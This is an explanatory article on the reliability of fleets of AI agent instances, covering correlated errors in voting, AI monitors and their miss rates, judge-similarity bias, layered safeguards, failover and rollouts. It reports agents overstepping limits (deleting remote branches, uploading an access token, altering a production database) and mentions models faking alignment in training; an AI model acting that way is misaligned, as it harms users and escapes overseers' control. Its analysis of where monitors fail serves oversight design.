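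As the last row of the table shows, a voting step that fails on 5% of tasks would largely erase the vote's advantage over Gemini alone. The operator can make the step safer by not requiring it to pick a winner. Knight and Leveson describe two systems that work this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and if they kept disagreeing, the system disconnected so that backup procedures could take over. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red when two programs disagreed. The 1,000-instance fleet likewise passes disagreements to a person, and Tunctürk and colleagues note that the analysis must then include that person's failure probability.

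The voting step also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same. In the earlier missile experiment, rounding had made correct programs appear to disagree, so Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers one function for comparing numbers. The function's limited precision then contributed to the shared fault with the cosines.

### How many approvals to require

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay a refund claim, the operator can require more or fewer approvals than a majority. Suppose three models vote, and each approves 90% of good claims and 20% of bad ones. Their errors on good claims are independent. The last column covers the case in which 10% of bad claims, perhaps those with a well-forged receipt, fool all three models, while each model still approves 20% of bad claims overall.

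| Approvals required | Good claims rejected | Bad claims paid, independent errors | Bad claims paid, some forgeries deceive all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 48.8% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 0.8% | 10.1% |

The best threshold depends on how common bad claims are and on what each error costs. If one claim in ten is bad, and paying a bad claim costs 36 times as much as rejecting a good one, then bad claims get a weight of 0.1 × 36/0.9 = 4. The operator should minimise the share of good claims rejected plus four times the share of bad claims paid. With independent errors, this sum is 0.44 if two approvals are required and 0.30 if three are, so unanimity is best. With the forgeries, unanimity still rejects many good claims but no longer stops many bad ones. The sum is then 0.55 for two approvals and 0.68 for three, so a majority is best.

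In the case with forgeries, unanimous approval is slightly weaker evidence that a claim is good than approval by two of the three models. About 1.5% of the claims that all three models approve are bad, compared with 1.3% of those that only two approve.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested such choices on 174,384 votes by 28 models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Repeated votes by one model had a median hidden-score correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three such votes was hardly better than one. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. At that correlation, if each model is right 80% of the time, the bell-curve model gives a majority vote an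 error rate of 14% even with an unlimited number of models.

Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items, chose thresholds for several cost ratios and measured the losses on the other half. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Thresholds that allowed for costs but assumed independence reduced this to 52.50, and allowing for correlations reduced it further to 50.77. Allowing for costs alone gave four-fifths of the improvement, so an operator who can't estimate correlations can still get most of the benefit. The items for estimation and testing came from the same four collections, so a fleet whose work changes may gain less.

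### When a second model repays its cost

Adding a second model to a vote should help more than adding another instance of the first, though another instance is usually easier to add. Chen compared the two options on a hard multiple-choice test, using models of similar accuracy. Three different models beat three runs of the best model by 2.7 percentage points on average, and the advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points across all 60 splits of the data. On MATH-500, where different models' errors were more closely correlated, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

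For the 1,000-instance fleet, the value of a second model depends on how many of the first model's failures it repeats. Suppose a second instance of the same model repeats 90% of them, while an equally accurate second model repeats 60%. If the operator stops every task on which the two disagree, and counts every joint failure as uncaught, 3,285 uncaught failures a year remain with one model and 2,190 with two. If the second model costs one cent more per task than another instance of the first, the extra cost is $365,000 a year, or about $333 for each failure prevented. The second model pays for itself if an uncaught failure costs more than that on average, though 2,190 is still far above the fleet's budget of one. Extra disagreements also add to the cost. Those caused by failures would rise from 730 to 2,920 a year, and correct answers that look different would add more.

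Each additional model usually helps less than the one before. If the models give numerical estimates, are equally accurate and have equally correlated errors, averaging two of them achieves half of the maximum reduction in variance, which is the reduction approached by averaging ever more models. A third model adds another sixth of that maximum, and a fourth adds a twelfth.

An operator can sometimes rule out a new model cheaply by grading past answers from all the candidates. On MATH-500, for example, the share of questions that every one of the 67 models got wrong was at least 3.0%, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. Even a perfect way of choosing among the models would therefore be right on at most 97.0% of questions. If the gain up to that limit isn't worth the extra cost, the operator has no reason to build a system that chooses among them.

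The same money might also buy a better single model. The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several ordinary versions of a program are better value than one excellent version, and that their advantage grows as reliability targets rise. Littlewood and colleagues found the evidence mixed. When they removed the worst versions from the missile experiment, the benefit of voting among three tended to grow, from 19-fold to as much as 92-fold. In the NASA experiment, the benefit ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold under different simulated sensor conditions, and it was smallest where the versions were most reliable. An operator who upgrades both models therefore has to measure the pair's benefit again.

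Records of ordinary failures can justify adding a second model, but they can't show that the pair meets a very strict failure budget. The pair would meet the fleet's budget if the two models failed independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, and that expert judgement is too weak to replace experiments. An operator who multiplies the two models' failure rates assumes independence, which Knight and Leveson's experiment had already contradicted at much higher failure rates.

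## Monitors that share the failures of the model they watch

By the last section's estimate, a second model still leaves the 1,000-instance fleet with about 2,190 uncaught failures a year. The operator can also add a *monitor*: a person, program or AI model that checks an instance's work and can stop it. A monitor's *miss rate* is the chance that it passes a failure, given that the failure has occurred. Then

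uncaught failures = tasks × failure probability per task × miss rate

The fleet fails 3,650 times a year, so allowing only one uncaught failure a year requires a miss rate below 1 in 3,650, or about 0.03%. The published miss rates for one widely used monitor in Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code are at least 200 times higher.

### Planted errors and actual failures

Actual failures are rare, so operators often test a monitor on planted errors. The result is too optimistic if the monitor tends to overlook errors on the same tasks on which the instance tends to make them. Let θ(x) again be the chance that an instance fails on task x, and let μ(x) be the chance that the monitor would miss a failure on that task. Errors planted on randomly chosen tasks measure the average of μ. Actual failures occur mostly where θ is high, and the miss rate on them is the average of θ × μ divided by the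 average of θ, which is p. This equals

average of μ + (covariance of θ and μ)/p

Because p is tiny, a very small covariance can dominate the result. Suppose that one task in 1,000 is hard, and that instances fail on 10% of hard tasks and never on others. The monitor misses 50% of errors on hard tasks and 1% on others. A test with planted errors would give a miss rate of 1.05% and predict 38 uncaught failures a year. But all the real failures occur on hard tasks, so the real miss rate is 50% and 1,825 failures a year get through.

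Planted errors can also differ in kind from real ones. Claude Code's auto mode is a monitor that uses AI classifiers to approve or block the agent's actions. The first two rows below are Anthropic's results as gu-log (2026) reports them. The third is from an independent test described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*.

| Actions that the monitor should have blocked | Number | Missed |
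|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 | 17% |
| Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% |

The table shows that one monitor can have very different miss rates for different failures, and an operator needs the rate for the failures that the fleet actually produces. It doesn't show that synthetic errors are always easier to catch, because the failures being compared are different. With only 52 real cases, the true rate behind the 17% could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

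Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet's monitor meets the budget would require it to catch about 11,000 actual failures in a row, or three years' worth. Someone must also find the misses, which raised no alarm. At a miss rate of 17%, only one task in 59,000 is an uncaught failure, so random audits would rarely find one. Complaints and staff reports take less effort. According to AI News, OpenAI compared the alerts from its monitor for internal coding agents with the cases that employees reported. If staff report 40 failures and the monitor flagged 36 of them, the estimated miss rate is 10%. That estimate is too low if people also tend to overlook what the monitor overlooks.

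### False alarms and the people who review them

The fleet does 100,000 tasks a day, of which ten fail. At the 0.4% false alarm rate that gu-log gives for auto mode on 10,000 real actions, the monitor would raise about 400 false alarms a day. Even if it missed just 5.7% of failures, only about one alarm in 43 would be genuine. Reviewing the alarms at five minutes each would take 34 hours a day.

Auto mode's first stage alone flags 8.5% of harmless actions, which would mean about 700 hours of review a day for the fleet. The second stage removes most of these false alarms but raises the miss rate on the synthetic cases from 1.8% to 5.7%. At the higher rate, the fleet would have about 140 more uncaught failures a year.

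These figures treat each task as one check. If a task has 25 actions and the monitor instead checks each one, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action interrupts nearly 10% of tasks. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer's team found at least one blocked action in roughly 10% of its session transcripts, though some of those blocks were presumably correct.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If the monitor misses a share m of failures and reviewers dismiss a share r of genuine alarms, the combined miss rate is m + (1 − m)r. Even if the monitor catches everything, reviewers who dismiss 1% of genuine alarms let through about 37 failures a year.

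### What each kind of monitor shares with the instance

| Monitor | What it shares | Failures it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Another instance of the same model | Weights, and often the prompt and documents | Those that come from gaps in training |
| A different model | Probably much of the training data, and sometimes the documents | Those on tasks that most models find hard |
| A person | The documents, and any explanation the instance gives | Rare ones in a long run of correct work, and persuasive ones |
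| A fixed rule or test | Its input data, and the operator's idea of what can go wrong | Those that break no rule |

A model that checks its own work has a weakness besides its shared weights. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models often rate an action as less risky when they have just taken it themselves than when they assess the same action afresh. A developer who tests a monitor only on other models' actions may therefore overestimate how well it will monitor its own.

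Starting a new session removes the earlier conversation but not the shared weights. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%, but this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. The benefit may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also excluded one set of same-model records because its origin was uncertain, and the rest lack raw model output. Because the errors were planted, the experiment doesn't test whether Claude overlooks the mistakes it tends to make.

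A monitor that runs on a different model may need to be considerably more capable than the instance it watches. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had AI judges compare answers that a model had improved using user feedback with answers it had improved without it. When Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly preferred the version with feedback in 80.8% of cases, compared with 67.6% for Qwen3-8B. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote them, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in only 54.6% of cases, about the same as Flash's 54.4% and little better than chance. An operator whose fleet already runs the strongest available model has no stronger model to use as a monitor.

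### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether AI judges are more lenient towards models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

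Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 85% of questions, CAPA is 0.57. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike the error correlation ρ, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It can also use the probabilities the models assign to each option, so a near-tie counts for less than a confident choice.

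Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-form answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each model separately, on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges and also deserve higher scores. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and it tended to be weaker for the larger judges.

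One pair of results gives a rough estimate of the miss rate. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, which was right on 41% of the multiple-choice questions. If the small model was no more accurate without the options, the judge must have passed at least (71 − 41)/59, or 51%, of its wrong answers. The judge passed 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, which was right on 51% of the multiple-choice questions, so the same calculation gives at least 33%. Because these are minimums, they don't prove that the judge missed a larger share of its relative's errors than of Llama's, but both are more than a thousand times the fleet's limit.

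Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This held even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Their evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests. A test of cause and effect would need to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its ability, and nobody has done this yet.

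Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, another type of judge. Because the paper counted disagreement with human raters as error, the raters' unwritten conventions could explain some of the overlap.

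### People as monitors

A person's mistakes probably overlap less with a model's than another model's mistakes do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. The comparison is loose because the people answered different questions, and it doesn't directly measure how often a person and a model err together.

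But people also miss a lot, for reasons of their own. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026), the testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic sells the classifier, and paid testers may be less careful than people whose own files are at risk. Still, if the testers' misses were independent of the classifier's, having a tester check every command the classifier passed would lower the miss rate only from 11% to 9.5%.

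Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, is more optimistic about combining people and AI. If a person notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%, Radpour calculates that both miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). This assumes that their misses are independent, and the true figure could be as high as 20%. Radpour gives reasons to expect little overlap, such as that a model doesn't get tired, but warns that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI. A reviewer who has just approved several hundred correct refunds is at serious risk of doing so.

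### Monitors simple enough to be perfect

A fixed program can beat an AI monitor at a narrow check. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models had to block faulty actions in an artificial test. In the easiest version of the test, each faulty action contained a value of the wrong type, and a 20-line program could catch every one. The models were right 60.9% of the time on average. When the instructions told them what to compare, they scored 99.7% or higher.

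Another advantage of a simple program is that it may have no faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows why this makes shared failure easier to handle, using the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain as an example. The station's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it is free of faults. The second system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor. Let pA be the chance that the complex system fails on a random demand, and pB the chance that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand.

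1. If the simple system is perfect, the two never fail together.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, that it fails whenever the complex system does.
3. A joint failure then requires that the complex system fails on this demand and that the simple one is imperfect.
4. Whether the simple system is imperfect is a fixed fact about it, the same for every demand. A failure of the complex system suggests that this demand is hard, but it doesn't make the simple system any more likely to be imperfect.
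5. The two events are therefore independent, and the chance of a joint failure is at most pA × pB.

With two fallible systems, step 4 doesn't hold, and the calculation needs the covariance of their difficulty functions, as in Littlewood and Miller's model.

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of pB from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 credible. With a monitor whose pB is 1 in 10,000, the fleet would have at most 0.37 uncaught failures a year on average. The actual number could be far higher, because one program checks every instance and pB is the probability that this program has a fault. Most likely the program is perfect and no failures get through. But if it has a fault, the whole fleet is affected, and up to 3,650 failures a year might pass.

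Assessors can also be wrong about both parts at once, for example if they misunderstand the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for this, making the bound roughly C + pA × pB. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which would allow the fleet 365 uncaught failures a year however good the monitor is. They argue that a monitor can avoid this term if it checks safety requirements directly, though failures of shared equipment such as sensors remain. In the fleet, a price list that both the instance and the monitor read is shared equipment. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, still treats the dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the two parts as a difficulty.

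Littlewood and Rushby also cite a rule for multiplying the claims and adding the doubts, which doesn't require the assessor's beliefs to be independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that the fleet's instances fail on fewer than 1 task in 10,000, and 95% confident that pB is below 1 in 3,650, can be at least 90% confident that the fleet meets its budget.

A monitor that works exactly as specified can still do harm if the rule it enforces is wrong. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor reset the equipment, as specified, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

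Rules for AI instances also leave many failures uncovered. A program can reliably block any refund larger than the price paid, but it won't stop a refund to the wrong customer. If the rules cover 90% of the fleet's 3,650 failures a year, the other 365 get through even if the program applies the rules perfectly. Simple monitors therefore suit failures that the operator can define exactly, such as a payment above a limit or the deletion of a protected file. They are much less useful for judging whether a reply is misleading.

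### Layers of safeguards

Besides a monitor, operators usually rely on the model's training, limits on what it may do, and checks after the event. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how often such layers would all fail together. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If a shared condition disabled all ten in 1% of cases, they would fail together at least 100 million times as often.

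Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe by asking which of seven conditions could defeat each one. For example, a model might pretend during training to share its developers' aims, or checking an answer might be no easier than producing it. Training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor all fit easily into current practice, but they shared almost all their weaknesses. The techniques with the fewest weaknesses were costly and would need a different way of building AI systems. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, had largely complementary weaknesses.

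The comparison rests on the researchers' judgement rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory. A shared weakness also doesn't prove that two techniques will fail on the same occasion. The method is still useful to an operator choosing between safeguards, because a less reliable safeguard can be more useful if its failures are different. Suppose a fleet has 3,650 failures a year and its first monitor misses 10% of them. A second monitor that also misses 10% of all failures, including 80% of those the first missed, leaves 292 uncaught each year. One that misses 30% of all failures, independently of the first, leaves about 110.

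### Clusters of alarms across the fleet

An alarm from one instance usually looks like an isolated mistake, but comparing alarms across the fleet can reveal a shared cause. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes separate incidents in which an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a production database. Anthropic traced all three to the model's eagerness to take initiative that the user hadn't intended.

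The operator has to classify alarms consistently to count similar ones. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor gives each suspicious interaction a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the interaction ending. The operator can then compare the number of alarms in each category with the usual number.

Suppose the fleet normally raises two alarms a day about refunds to the wrong account. Each instance raises one about every 500 days, so nobody watching a single instance would notice a tenfold increase. If the alarms are independent, eight or more in one day should happen by chance about once in two and a half years. But an operator who tracks 50 such categories would see that many in some category by chance about every 18 days. Raising the threshold to ten alarms reduces these false alerts to about one every 14 months.

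When alarms cluster, the operator can look for something the affected tasks share, such as a document, a tool or a prompt version. If eight of ten alarms involve a form that only 2% of tasks use, the form is the first thing to check. A cluster that follows an update is a reason to halt the update. If the tasks in a cluster have no input in common, the instances may be acting together. Clusters of false alarms are also worth tracing, because correcting one rule may save hundreds of reviews.

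This kind of analysis can work even with a poor monitor. Take the earlier example in which the fleet misreads a supplier's changed form 3,650 times in an afternoon. A monitor that catches half of these failures raises its tenth alarm after about 20 failures. One that catches only 1% does so after about 1,000, which is late but still leaves time to prevent most of the damage. A monitor that misreads the form in the same way raises no alarms. The operator therefore also needs signals that don't depend on any model's reading of the form, such as the total value of refunds per hour or the number of customer complaints.

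## Spare capacity and switching to a backup

A monitor prevents harm by stopping work, but customers also need the work to get done. Instances also stop for other reasons, such as a broken server or an outage at the company that runs the model. In the 1,000-instance fleet, about twenty spare instances cover breakdowns affecting one instance at a time, but no number of spares on the same model can cover an outage of the model service.

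### How many spares a fleet needs

*Availability* is the share of time for which a system works. It depends on the mean time between failures (here, the average working time from one repair to the next breakdown) and the mean time to repair:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

An instance that works for 99 hours on average and then takes an hour to restore has an availability of 99%. Halving the repair time raises this to 99.5%, and so does doubling the time between failures.

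Suppose the operator needs 1,000 working instances, and each is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. With s spares, the fleet falls short only when more than s of its 1,000 + s instances are down at once, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that.

| Spares | Chance that at least 1,000 instances work | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 8,760 |
| 10 | 57% | 3,800 |
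| 15 | 95% | 470 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 17 |
| 21 | 99.9% | 7 |
| 25 | 99.998% | 0.2 |

Ten spares match the average number of instances that are down, so they are too few nearly half the time. Twenty-one spares are enough 99.9% of the time and add about 2% to the fleet. A fleet of ten would need two spares, or 20% more instances, to be covered as reliably, because chance variation is proportionally larger in a small fleet.

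Suppose the shared model service is also down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. The fleet then has its 1,000 working instances 99.4% of the time with 21 spares and 99.5% of the time with unlimited spares. Either way, the outages interrupt about 182,500 tasks a year, and the operator can reduce that number only by shortening the outages or switching to a backup.

### Broken servers

Spares work well against hardware failures, which mostly affect one server at a time. For *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) analysed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with about 24,000 accelerators (the chips that train and run AI models), eight to a server. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller had 2.34. For large jobs, the failure rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of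 servers, as expected if servers fail independently.

At the higher rate, a server works for about 154 days between failures. If each of the fleet's 1,000 instances had its own server and repairs took a day, 16 spare servers would be enough 99.9% of the time. If repairs took a week, the operator would need about 68. The failure rate comes from clusters that trained models, so servers that only run models may fail at a different rate.

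Some months are also much worse than the average. In the larger cluster, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, and some of the increases had a shared cause. In late 2023, for instance, the main source of failures was a bug in a driver, the software that operates a chip. At the highest rate, with one-day repairs, the fleet would need 32 spares, and the 16 chosen from the average would suffice less than half the time.

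A replacement also does little good if the faulty server stays in service. Meta's software checks every server every five minutes and withdraws those that fail. Some servers passed the checks but kept making jobs fail, and engineers found 40 of these "lemons" by looking at their history. Removing them cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%. One job that used 1,024 accelerators failed and restarted 35 times. Because it had high priority, its restarts interrupted other jobs 548 times.

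### The cost of a full duplicate

An operator who fears losing a whole site can keep a second one large enough to do all the work. Uber did this for years. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues) describes two regions that each had enough computers for the company's entire worldwide traffic, so on average only about 20% of processor capacity was in use. According to four years of records, Uber needed the full duplicate for less than 20 hours a year, when it had to replace most of a region at a busy time.

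Uber now lets less important services run on capacity reserved for critical ones. If a region fails at a busy time, software immediately shuts down test systems and internal tools. It moves moderately important services to machines that normally analyse data, and critical services take over the freed capacity. The internal tools return within an hour. During a real 17-hour failover in January 2026, the replacement machines were ready in about eight minutes, and core trip services stayed 99.97% available.

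Uber aims to reduce its capacity from 2 times what normal traffic needs to 1.3 times. It has removed about one million of its four million processor cores, which leaves it with roughly 1.5 times. The most laborious part was making sure critical services could run while the others were off. Bansal and colleagues' tools found 4,155 cases in which a more important service would have failed without a less important one.

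The 1,000-instance fleet could save money in a similar way. Two sites that can each do all the work need 2,000 instances. If 40% of tasks can wait, two sites of 600 are enough, because either site can do the urgent 60% alone. If one site failed for 17 hours, about 28,000 tasks would be waiting. Once it was back, the fleet's 200 extra instances could clear them in about a day and a half.

Uber decided against renting machines only when a site fails. This looks even cheaper, but Uber would need several hundred thousand cores or more within minutes, and no large cloud provider would guarantee them. A fleet of 1,000 instances needs far fewer, but a second site doesn't help if both sites depend on the same model service and that service fails.

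### How often AI services are down

Ookla, a company that measures internet services, studied 471 days of US reports to Downdetector, a website where users report problems. It counted a day as a disruption if a service received more than ten times its median number of reports. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had a combined six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

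These figures count user reports, not measured downtime, so they are a poor basis for comparing services. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, which lowers its median for the whole period. Growth in users alone could therefore put later days over the threshold. Popular services also attract more reports. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT's reports peaked at more than 35,000 and Claude's at about 1,400, although Claude's main incident lasted longer.

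Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected the providers' own published uptime figures for the 90 days to early September 2026. The last column extends each figure to a full year.

| Service | Reported uptime | Hours down per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, website | 99.4% | 53 |
| Claude, programming interface | 99.5% | 44 |
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 32 |
| OpenAI, programming interfaces | 99.94% | 5 |

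The example's 0.5% is therefore realistic for one major provider and pessimistic for another. The figures are averages over many models and customer types, so a particular fleet may do better or worse.

Some outages result from software updates, but an outage can also start outside the AI company. OpenAI (2026) attributes a disruption of nearly seven hours on 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. Service had begun to recover when the provider's automatic protection against traffic floods caused a second wave of errors. Luke Kehoe of Ookla, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), argues that a business that relies on an AI service takes on the cloud company's risks as well as the AI provider's.

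Different providers can go down together. If two services failed independently and each was down 0.5% of the time, both would be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems at once for more than an hour. Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, found no public evidence of a common cause, and a single overlap can't prove there was one. The dependence is clearer in an earlier example he gives. In June 2025, a failure at Google Cloud also disabled several services of Cloudflare, another infrastructure company, because one of those services stored its data with an outside supplier that failed in the same incident. Operators choosing a backup model should therefore check where it runs before they compare its quality with that of other models.

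### Switching to another model

*Failover* to another model begins with detecting that the first one is down. Providers' status pages often lag behind users' complaints, so Tauschek recommends that operators send regular test requests to the exact models they use. Suppose a program sends one every ten seconds and switches after three failures in a row. It detects a complete outage within about 30 seconds, but if 1% of test requests fail at random, it also switches needlessly about every four months. Requiring four failures reduces needless switches to about one every 32 years and delays detection by only ten seconds. A service that replies promptly with worse answers would pass this test, so the operator also needs to check the content of some replies.

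The backup then has to take over work in progress. Up to 1,000 tasks may be half finished when the outage begins, and some instances will have taken actions they hadn't yet recorded. If one of them had just paid a refund, its replacement may pay it again. To prevent this, the operator can store each task's progress outside the AI provider and give every refund a unique number, so that the payment system rejects a second payment with the same number.

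A different model may also format its output in a way that other programs can't read, or interpret the same instruction more loosely. If the backup handles all 182,500 tasks that arrive during the 44 hours and fails on 1 in 1,000, compared with the usual model's 1 in 10,000, it produces about 182 failures instead of 18. That raises the fleet's yearly total of failures by only 4.5%, but the monitor may miss a larger fraction of them if the operator has tuned it to the usual model's mistakes. Sending the backup a small share of ordinary tasks all year would reveal such problems before an outage does.

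Finally, other customers may overload the backup by switching to it at the same time. Suppose two equal providers each run at 60% of capacity. If one fails and all its customers move, demand on the other rises to 120% of its capacity. After an hour, it has a backlog equal to 12 minutes of work at full capacity, and the backlog is still growing.

Automatic retries make this worse. If a task takes 25 calls to the model, the fleet normally sends about 29 requests a second. If all 1,000 instances retried once a second, the fleet would send 1,000 requests a second. Tauschek suggests queues, limits on the request rate, and *circuit breakers*, which stop sending requests to a failing service for a while. The operator can also move only urgent tasks to the backup and let the rest wait.

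### When stopping is unsafe

Switching to a backup makes sense only if a delay would do more harm than the backup's extra mistakes. A fleet that processes refunds can often stop, because refunds can wait. But an instance that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it unusable, and an assistant to emergency dispatchers can't keep callers waiting. The operator therefore has to decide in advance, for each type of task, whether to wait, use another model or hand the work to a person.

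Whether a robotaxi should stop when it is unsure what to do can depend on the whole fleet. Stopping avoids a wrong turn, but it also blocks the road. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, observes that during a power cut in San Francisco some robotaxis blocked others. Clearing such a jam may require someone to move particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

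### People as spare capacity

The power cut began on 20 December 2025 and left nearly a third of the city without electricity. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

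*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The city's backup for the cars' own requests was Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. The same surge delayed that line, according to a public hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. City dispatchers called the line 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer.

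Many autonomous vehicles share remote staff as spare capacity, so the arithmetic resembles that for spare instances. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty for 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often their vehicles need help. The request rates below are therefore only illustrative.

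Suppose each request takes one worker one minute, and each car sends one request an hour at a random time. The staff then receive 50 requests a minute on average and can answer 70. Chance pushes the number above 70 in only about 0.3% of minutes. If a shared cause makes every car send two requests an hour, 100 requests arrive each minute, and after an hour 1,800 are waiting. A car that sends a request at that point waits 26 minutes. The backlog may itself cause more requests.

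Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars send fewer requests. It says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when the fleet was smaller, and is now giving every car information about regional power cuts so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue in the next power cut. But it replaces many separate human checks with one rule for the whole fleet, so a mistake in that rule could affect every car.

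The refund fleet faces a similar choice when a supplier changes a form. Suppose the instances notice that they can't read the new version and ask a person for help 3,650 times in an afternoon. At five minutes each, the answers would take 304 hours, or more than 30 hours for each of ten reviewers. The question is the same each time, so software could group the requests by form, send one to a reviewer, and apply the answer to every task. A second reviewer should check the answer before it is used, because any error would be repeated 3,650 times.

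## Updates, rollbacks and restarts across a fleet

When instances share a model, the operator can correct every instance by changing the weights or the system prompt once, often within a day, whereas a mechanic has to repair each lorry in a fleet separately. A new fault spreads just as quickly. Suppose an update prevents half of the example fleet's ten failures a day but introduces a fault that makes 1 task in 1,000 fail. The fleet then has 105 failures a day, 100 of them from the new fault.

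### What a canary release can find

In a *canary release*, the operator updates a small part of the fleet first, to find faults before the rest receives the update. If 10 of the 1,000 instances run the update for a day, they do 1,000 tasks. If a fault affects each task independently with probability q, it appears at least once in those tasks with probability 1 − (1 − q)^1,000.

| Share of tasks with the fault | Failures a year in the whole fleet | Chance that it appears in one day | Time needed for a 95% chance |
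|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 36,500 | 63% | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,650 | 10% | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 365 | 1% | 300 days |
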